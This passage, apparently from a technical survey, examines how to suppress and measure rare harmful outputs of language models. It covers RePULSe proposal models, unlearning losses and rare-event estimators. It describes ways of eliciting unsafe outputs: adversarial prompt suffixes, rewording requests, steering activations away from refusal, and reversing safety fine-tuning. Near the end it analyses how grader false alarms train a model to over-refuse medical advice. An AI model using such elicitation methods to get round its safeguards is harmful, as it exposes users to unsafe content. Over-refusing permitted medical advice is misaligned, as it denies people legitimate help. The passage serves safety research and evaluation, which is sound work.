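By the end, the policy typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute this repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of a penalty for losing fluency. The proposal often began with the same word as the policy and followed it with a mild insult, so it had learned which bad outputs were still closest to what the policy would write, as the target requires.

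A KL penalty with a coefficient τ of 0.1 or 1 gave essentially the same results. With τ = 10, the policy wrote phrases such as "college professor", and RePULSe still reached a lower probability of bad outputs than the reward-transformed version of REINFORCE at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

### The same penalty without a proposal

The reward transformation is a good test of whether the proposal is necessary, because if the policy is its own proposal, the second term of RePULSe's gradient is equivalent in expectation to lowering the rewards. With the threshold target, every bad output's reward falls by α/p, which is the growing penalty multiplier from the previous section.

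With exact gradients, RePULSe and this growing penalty are therefore the same method, but with sampled outputs they differ in how often a penalty occurs. If p is one in a million and α = 0.1, sampling from the policy would produce about one bad output in a million draws, which would be penalised with a weight of 100,000. Sampling from a good proposal instead produces a bad output at every step, with a weight of 0.1.

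The factor p differs between prompts and is hard to estimate, so Zhao and colleagues dropped it in their comparison method. That method replaces the reward r with r − αe^(−βr), which leaves high rewards almost unchanged and makes low ones much lower. They also tested RePULSe with the policy itself as the proposal.

### Results with longer answers

Two further experiments used models that follow instructions. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted an output as bad if its reward was below a threshold:

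| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | about 1 billion |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad if the reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient τ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Outputs per test prompt | 5 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading outputs and set them low enough that most outputs below them were egregiously bad. These low thresholds miss some undesirable outputs but avoid counting much harmless nonsense as undesirable.

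RePULSe samples from two models, so each step takes about twice as much computing time. To compensate, RePULSe made two passes through the prompts while the other methods made four. All methods therefore drew the same number of outputs, but RePULSe updated the policy half as often.

Each method has settings that trade average return against bad outputs, so Zhao and colleagues compared the best combinations of the two that each method could reach. RePULSe did better with SmolLM where the probability of a bad output was low, and with Llama it improved the trade-off more generally. Its advantage grew when every method made the same number of policy updates. The results were similar for the average return of the worst 0.01% of outputs from SmolLM and the worst 0.3% from Llama.

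Zhao and colleagues chose those two percentages so that the worst outputs scored about as low as the ones they counted as bad. This suggests that the probabilities of a bad output were roughly 0.01% and 0.3%. At 0.01%, a test of 50,000 outputs would contain about five bad ones, or 50 over ten runs. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about failures that occur once in ten thousand outputs, but none about failures that occur once in a million.

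They also tested resistance to attack by automatically searching for text that makes a bad output more likely when added to a prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 sampled outputs was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate in both settings, though the test used only ten prompts. The result still suggests that penalising supplied outputs changed more than the probabilities of those outputs.

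### What the KL penalty costs

A KL penalty puts a floor under the bad probability, and Zhao and colleagues point out that going below it must lower the return. The two-outcome model shows how much. With RePULSe's extra term, the log-odds change at the rate

du/ds = −2(1 − p)(τp(u − u*) + α)

where u* is again the log-odds at the floor. Below the floor, the KL term pushes u back up with a strength of τp(u* − u). This strength reaches a maximum of about τp*/e, with p* the bad probability at the floor, because p shrinks faster than the distance grows. In the earlier example with τ = 2 and a floor of 0.37%, the maximum is 0.0027. Any α above that pushes p through the floor and on towards zero.

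Eliminating the bad output completely would lower the return by only about τp*, or 0.0074 in this example. In the two-outcome model, a KL penalty is therefore not a serious obstacle to eliminating it once something else supplies bad samples. The larger losses of return that Zhao and colleagues saw at high values of α presumably came from damage to good outputs, which this model leaves out.

### Two lessons from variants

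An early version of RePULSe failed because it used REINFORCE on outputs from the target, with their average reward as the baseline, instead of penalising every output. Suppose three outputs have rewards of −9, −7 and −5. The average is −7 and the advantages are −2, 0 and +2, so the update makes the output with reward −5 more probable. The policy soon learned to write text that was bad but not the worst.

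A higher baseline fixes this. With a baseline of 4, the advantages become −13, −11 and −9. Raising the baseline subtracts 11 from every advantage, which is equivalent to adding a plain penalty on every output. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the plain penalty alone. Taking the baseline from the policy's own average reward worked about as well in preliminary tests.

The other lesson is that the training threshold may work better when it is higher than the one used to count bad outputs. In preliminary tests with SmolLM, they tried an on-policy reward transformation that subtracts a constant from every reward below a threshold. They counted outputs with rewards below −5 as bad, but a training threshold of −3 gave fewer of these than a threshold of −5 did. They suspect that suppression carries over from the mildly bad outputs to the worse ones. This fits the earlier calculation in which penalties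 on a common output suppress a similar rare one, since outputs just below −3 should be more common than those below −5. A higher threshold is easy to try and doesn't require a proposal, but it will also penalise more acceptable outputs.

### When the original model is already good

According to Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe's advantage probably depends on being close to the end of useful training. With lower KL coefficients, which make training converge more slowly, two passes of RePULSe could still beat two passes of the other methods, but did much worse than four passes of them. Halving the number of ordinary updates hurts results considerably while those updates are still helping.

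They also expect the method to be harder to use on a well-trained model, because its proposal would start with few bad outputs to learn from. In the SmolLM experiment, the proposal drew 100,000 outputs per pass. If it began as a copy of a policy with p = one in a million, it would produce an average of 0.1 bad outputs in the first pass.

Graded rewards can help, as they did in the maze experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, because the proposal model can learn to write slightly worse answers first and then much worse ones. But if a model's harmful outputs are unlike its mildly bad ones, learning to write the mildly bad ones may not help the proposal model reach the harmful ones.

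Developers may also be able to make a proposal without this search. The simplest is the model from before safety training. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) goes further and reverses the change fine-tuning made to the token log-probabilities. If training cut a bad output from 1% to one in a million, reversing the whole change restores 1%. In the two-outcome model, reversing 1.5 times the change raises the output to about 50%.

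*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead shifts the model's internal activations away from refusal, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters its weights. These three papers use their proposals to measure failure rates, but training could in principle penalize the outputs sampled from them. Reversing a fine-tune only brings back failures that the fine-tune suppressed, so it would help little with failures that training never affected.

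### How hard should training push on a supplied output?

RePULSe penalizes a supplied bad output by plain gradient ascent on the usual language-modelling loss, −log π. The strength of this penalty doesn't depend on how rare the output already is. But the loss has no upper limit, so the update never stops.

*Unlikelihood training* instead raises log(1 − π) for each token of the bad output. Zhao and colleagues note that this multiplies the push on a token of probability π by π/(1 − π). The factor is 1 at a probability of 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and 0.000001 at one in a million. In the two-outcome model, u then falls at a rate of 2p, the same rate as when training raises the log-probability of the good output, so supplying the bad output has no advantage.

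Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, offers something in between. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts preference training, which normally needs a preferred and a rejected answer, to rejected answers alone. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss as

(2/κ) × log(1 + (π/π_ref)^κ)

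Here π_ref is the output's probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before unlearning, and κ is a positive constant that the papers call β. The loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it with respect to log π gives the strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent:

2(π/π_ref)^κ / (1 + (π/π_ref)^κ)

This factor equals 1 at the start, when π = π_ref, and shrinks as π falls. Unlike the unlikelihood factor, it depends on how far the probability has fallen, not on how low it started, so an output that starts at one in a million is still pushed down at full strength at first. As κ approaches zero, the factor stays close to 1 for longer and the method approaches gradient ascent.

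The table gives the training time for three successive tenfold reductions in the two-outcome model. The bad output starts at one in a million, and every supplied sample is that output:

| Loss on the supplied output | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Negative preference optimisation, κ = 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation, κ = 0.9 | 2.5 | 16 | 122 |
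| Unlikelihood | 4.5 million | 45 million | 450 million |

After long training, negative preference optimisation makes each tenfold reduction take 10^κ times as long as the one before. The 2025 paper uses κ = 0.9, which makes this factor about 8, close to the factor of ten in ordinary training. A small κ keeps most of the speed of gradient ascent while limiting the loss.

Long answers complicate the choice. If each of 100 tokens falls to 90% of its original probability, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.003% of its original value. With κ = 0.9 and the loss applied to the whole answer, the push is then about 0.00015, which is practically zero. The sampled wording may be well suppressed by then, but such a small change per token leaves thousands of other wordings of the same answer possible.

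### Damage to the rest of the model

*LEAF-OPD* (2026) notes that gradient ascent alone can seriously damage a model's general abilities. Unlearning methods therefore usually add a second objective on data the model should retain. RePULSe uses the REINFORCE term and the KL penalty for this purpose.

The softmax alone causes some of the damage. If three good tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and a bad token has a probability of one in a million, lowering the bad token's log p until it is ten times rarer raises the leading token's probability to about 0.85. Another tenfold reduction raises it to about 0.95. Nearly all of this increase comes from the other two good tokens, through the squeeze effect described earlier. *SPS* (2026) argues that the effect also holds for whole sequences.

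Ordinary policy gradients follow the same path in this example, but would take millions of units of training time to reach the first of these points. So the loss of variety becomes noticeable only with a method that actually suppresses rare outputs. If all three good tokens earn the same reward, the reward doesn't restore the balance among them, so a KL penalty or some other restraint is needed to restore it.

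The smallest change that removes a bad output would keep the good outputs in their original proportions, here 7 to 2 to 1. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) propose a loss that aims for this minimal change in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. Their loss would be a natural replacement for gradient ascent in RePULSe, which allows any loss that lowers the probability of the supplied outputs.

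The choice of supplied outputs also matters. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that unlearning becomes unstable and harms general performance when the material to be forgotten doesn't match the model's knowledge. It also cites similar problems when developers repeat unlearning on partly forgotten material. Penalising a bad output long after its probability has become negligible may do similar harm. RePULSe reduces the mismatch by weighting outputs by their current probability under the policy, but it continues to penalise some output on every prompt.

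*CiPO* (2026) handles the mismatch by collecting new bad answers from the current model in each round. It pairs them with fixed preferred answers, so the loss also directs the probability taken from bad answers toward the preferred ones. This works only while the model still produces bad answers often enough to collect. A broad supply of bad outputs can also help. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), negative preference optimisation preserved general performance better than the paper's own GRPO method, and the paper attributes this to the former's fuller collection of text to forget. Such collections are hard to obtain in practice, but a proposal model that covers many kinds of bad output could provide one.

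Even if training makes a bad output very unlikely, later training may make it more likely again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can bring back the forgotten content. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether RePULSe's suppression of bad outputs lasts through further fine-tuning.

### The risk of a harmful proposal

A good proposal is a model trained to be harmful. In the examples from the end of training, the SmolLM and Llama proposals often complied with requests that the trained policies declined. Models this small can do little damage, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could cause significant harm if someone released, stole or otherwise misused it.

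They give two reasons to think the added risk is limited. First, the proposal becomes less harmful as the policy improves, because the target follows the policy. Second, anyone who can train a model with a reward could already train a harmful one by reversing the reward's sign, so the method creates no new capability.

The second argument holds for an attacker who has the model's weights, a reward model and enough computing power. It is weaker for a company that keeps its strongest model private, because the proposal would be something new to steal. The proposal would also be more revealing than an ordinary harmful model, because its training favours the bad outputs that the deployed model is still most likely to produce. The first argument also has a drawback, since a proposal that stops finding bad outputs is safer to keep but no longer useful for training.

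Developers can guard the proposal model as closely as the main model during training and delete it afterward. They can also avoid storing a second, harmful set of weights by creating the proposal temporarily, either by steering activations or by reversing a fine-tune, but the method for doing so is then as sensitive as the weights would be. If the model is an agent that uses software tools, sampling a bad output can mean carrying out a harmful action, so the proposal would have to run in an environment where its actions have no real effects.

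## How can one tell how much bad probability remains?

A developer can estimate how rare bad outputs have become by sampling outputs and counting the bad ones. Bad outputs that seldom turn up in training also seldom turn up in this test, so the count is usually zero. Each tenfold reduction in p, the probability of a bad output, means the test needs about ten times as many samples.

### What a test without failures proves

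If the bad probability is p, the chance that N independent samples contain no bad output is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when Np equals log 20, or about 3. So if a test of N samples finds no bad outputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound on p is 0.03% after ten thousand samples without a failure, and three in a million after a million. At that upper bound, a billion queries would still produce about 3,000 bad outputs.

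| True bad probability | Chance of no failure in 10,000 samples | Chance of no failure in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Suppose that the average reward has levelled off during training and that the last 10,000 outputs contained no failure. A sample this size would be free of failures 90% of the time if p were one in 100,000, and practically always if p were one in a billion, so it barely helps distinguish the two values. The average reward doesn't help either, because failures this rare barely affect it. Ruling out one in 100,000 takes 300,000 samples without a failure, and supporting one in a billion takes three billion. Adding samples from earlier in the run doesn't solve this, because earlier versions of the model produced them.

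The rule also assumes that the prompt for each output is drawn independently from the prompts of interest. In the earlier example, one prompt in a hundred has p = 10% and the rest have p = 0, so the average is 0.1%. Sampling one output for each of 10,000 random prompts would almost certainly produce failures. Sampling 100 outputs for each of 100 random prompts would include no bad prompt 37% of the time, and the rule would then wrongly put the average below 0.03%.

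Counting failures is good enough to measure rates like the 0.063% that OpenAI found for GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks. Measuring much lower rates requires a method that gets more information from each sample.

### Random inputs to small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a deliberately simple version of the problem. They used three small transformers that always output their most probable token, so only the input was random. The inputs were random strings, such as English words in no particular order, and the rare event was the model producing a chosen target as its next token. The targets had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. The measured probabilities are rough for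 the rarest targets, since a one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare target output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the target more likely, samples from those, and corrects for the oversampling with importance weights. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. One version runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits its last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated.

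Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is likely to fail when the search finds no input that triggers the event. Extrapolation could also help with training. Training against the examples that importance sampling finds is essentially adversarial training, but if an estimate of p doesn't depend on finding bad examples, developers could train the model to lower that estimate directly, which would give a training signal against outputs that nobody has sampled.

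### Forecasting the worst prompt

Because much of the risk in deployment often comes from a few prompts with an unusually high p, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest p among far more prompts than they have tested. Their paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calls a prompt's p its elicitation probability.

Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in prompts also shrinks it by a third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have p ≈ 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 will have p ≈ 1.7%. This pattern means that −log(−log p) for the worst prompt rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this. Jones and colleagues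 fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

For the test, a version of Claude that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

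In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured p as the model's probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in that sentence. This takes a single run of the model, but it misses the many other wordings in which an answer can give the same information. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If the most dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, or if users start writing a new kind of prompt, the ten highest values will not reflect those prompts.

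### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* deals with the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The researchers first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, none of them disguised to get past a model's safety training. An automated judge scored every answer. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, and compares it with the usual quick test, in which the model answers once and always picks its most probable token:

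| Model | One answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing so many answers, the researchers use the proposal mentioned earlier, a less safe version of the model with altered internal activations. If q(y) is the probability of answer y under this version and π(y) its probability under the original, the estimate from N samples is

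estimate of p = (1/N) × sum of π(y)/q(y) over the harmful answers

Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and that they are on average 5,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. RePULSe rescales its importance weights to add up to 1, but this estimate depends on the unscaled weights.

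A stronger alteration makes harmful answers more common, but it also makes them less like the ones the original would give, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. The researchers therefore searched for the setting that best balances the two effects. Their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they report estimating a rate of one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But at that rate, 10,000 samples would contain only about one harmful answer, and a count of one gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which the count was zero, so it hardly tests the method below one in 10,000.

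The prompt's wording greatly affected the estimates. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewrite. The lowest estimates cannot be checked, but plain sampling supports the high ones. On a subset of 100 requests, sampling 100 answers per prompt from this model produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. A low p on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that p is low when the same request is worded differently.

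The researchers also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share s of test prompts has p above some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that limit is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the prompts into test prompts and new prompts at random, which presumably put rewrites of the same request in both sets. That would make the worst case easier to predict than it is for prompts from real users.

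### Failures that the proposal misses

An estimate from a less safe model can be badly wrong without looking wrong. Suppose p is one in 10,000, and the proposal often produces one kind of failure, which accounts for a tenth of p, but produces the other kind only once in a million samples. Nearly every run of 500 samples will then give an estimate of about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. About one run in 2,000 will include the other kind, whose weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 18%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all runs is correct, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low figure.

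Using the same proposal for training and testing makes this worse, because training doesn't penalise the failures that the proposal misses and the test doesn't count them.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* addresses much rarer events and treats coverage as the main difficulty. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, under a KL penalty that increases if the importance weights become too uneven. But the researchers warn that the weights can look even in every batch while whole groups of failures remain unseen.

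The tests used GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, such as "Sorceress", in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". These events don't matter for safety, but their true probabilities are easy to calculate. A model computes the probability of every possible next token at each step, so the researchers could add up the target token's probabilities along ordinary outputs instead of waiting for it to appear.

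For 60 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 128 samples from the trained copy of GPT-2 typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 in 95% of runs. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples. For continuations of 50 tokens and events between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, getting within a factor of ten in 95% of runs took about 1,100 samples after training, compared with 92 million by plain sampling. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing time. Plain sampling is more efficient for common events. To estimate the probability that three common words appear in a given order, which happens 0.26% of the time, the method needed about 60 times as much computing time as plain sampling.

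To guide the search, the method needs a substitute measure that rises as outputs get closer to the event. For the single-token events, this was the target's own probability, which is a nearly ideal guide. Harmful behaviours have no such direct measure, so the paper suggests using a necessary step. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the step could be issuing a delete command. A measure that is too broad mainly wastes samples, but one that misses some way of failing can leave the copy with too few examples of it.

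The researchers measure errors in factors of ten, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error, because the usual measure, squared relative error, favors underestimates. It is 81 for an estimate that is ten times too high but never more than 1 for an estimate that is too low, so a method that always returned zero could beat one that sometimes overestimates.

### Moving samples during generation

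Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample every token from the original model rather than from a proposal distribution. They stop at intervals to decide which partial answers should get more continuations.

Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 98 look harmless while two look as if they might turn toxic. The method continues 50 copies from each group. The total weight of each group stays the same, so each harmless-looking copy has a weight of 0.0196 and each suspicious one 0.0004. If five of the suspicious copies end up toxic and none of the other copies do, the estimated probability of a toxic answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Without the copying, the two suspicious beginnings would have produced an average of only 0.2 toxic answers.

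The estimate is unbiased for any grouping of the answers, but the grouping determines how noisy it is. In a test with a small story-writing model, toxic stories had a probability of about one in 80,000. Grouping partial stories by how toxic they already were took about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. The best variant grouped them by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity later, and needed 2.2 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Even with this small gain, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself. The reference value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

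The method is more useful when the definition of a failure changes. In one experiment, lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling raised the true probability of failure from 0.004% to 0.029%. Reusing samples from the less safe version of the model gave an estimate of 0.012%, because that version had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. Reusing the weighted samples gave 0.0285%. But the method helps little with failures that look like ordinary answers until the end, because nothing early in the answer shows that it should be copied.

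### Testing a model from the outside

The less safe version and the weighted ensemble both need access to the model's internals. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One way to estimate a small probability is to break it into several larger ones. Suppose the failure is an extremely long answer. The method samples some prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, generates similar prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest one kept, and repeats. If it does this three times and 30% of the answers in the last set are long enough to count as failures, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. With 50 prompts in each of the four sets, that would take about 200 answers. The same number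 of answers to ordinary random prompts would have only a 6% chance of including a failure.

Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 answers, but only for over-long and repetitive text. Length and repetition can be measured by degree, so the method can approach these failures in steps. It can't do this for a failure that gives no sign of getting closer. The method also creates artificial prompts by using another language model to turn random numbers into tokens. This makes the prompt distribution exact and repeatable, but the prompts are unlike anything users write. The researchers therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in use.

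### When the grader errs more often than the model

All these methods need a grader to decide which outputs are bad. Wu and Hilton's target tokens can be identified with certainty, but a grader that judges harmfulness makes mistakes. Suppose that one output in 100,000 is bad, and that the grader catches every bad output but also flags one harmless output in 1,000. Among a million outputs, it will correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 1,000. About 99% of the flagged outputs are then harmless, and the measured failure rate is about a hundred times the true rate.

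Reducing p further, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, lowers the measured rate only from 0.101% to 0.100%. To tell these apart by counting flags, the developer would need about 40 million outputs and would have to know the grader's error rate to within 1% of its value. With a perfect grader, 300,000 outputs would be enough.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's false alarms, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's outputs, rightly or wrongly. If half of the proposal's outputs are harmless, the harmless ones have an average weight of about 2. One false alarm among 500 samples would then add about 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, 40 times a true failure rate of one in 10,000.

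False alarms could also inflate the results after 10,000 samples per request. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if none of the answers were harmful. The figure for Olmo was 17.9%, so if the judge errs equally often on every request, its error rate on Olmo's answers can't be much above one in 50,000. The error rate may be higher for models whose refusals include more detail.

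Checking the flagged outputs with a second grader can remove most of the false alarms. If the second grader wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, about one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain, alongside the 10 real failures. This works only if the two graders make different mistakes, which is doubtful for two similar language models. People could also read the roughly 1,010 flagged outputs. Neither check finds the bad outputs that the first grader missed.

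In training, the grader from this example would give 99% of its penalties to harmless answers. If these false alarms are spread randomly among harmless answers, they mostly cancel out over many samples and only make the updates noisier. But they may well concentrate on answers that resemble harmful ones, such as frank medical advice. Suppose such advice makes up 1% of all outputs, and the grader flags a tenth of it and no other harmless answers. The overall false-alarm rate is still one in 1,000. The expected gradient on the logit is about −0.001 for the medical advice and −0.00001 for the bad output, so training pushes about a hundred times harder against the medical advice. As p falls, the push against the bad output weakens further, while the model continues to be trained away from medical advice until it seldom gives any.
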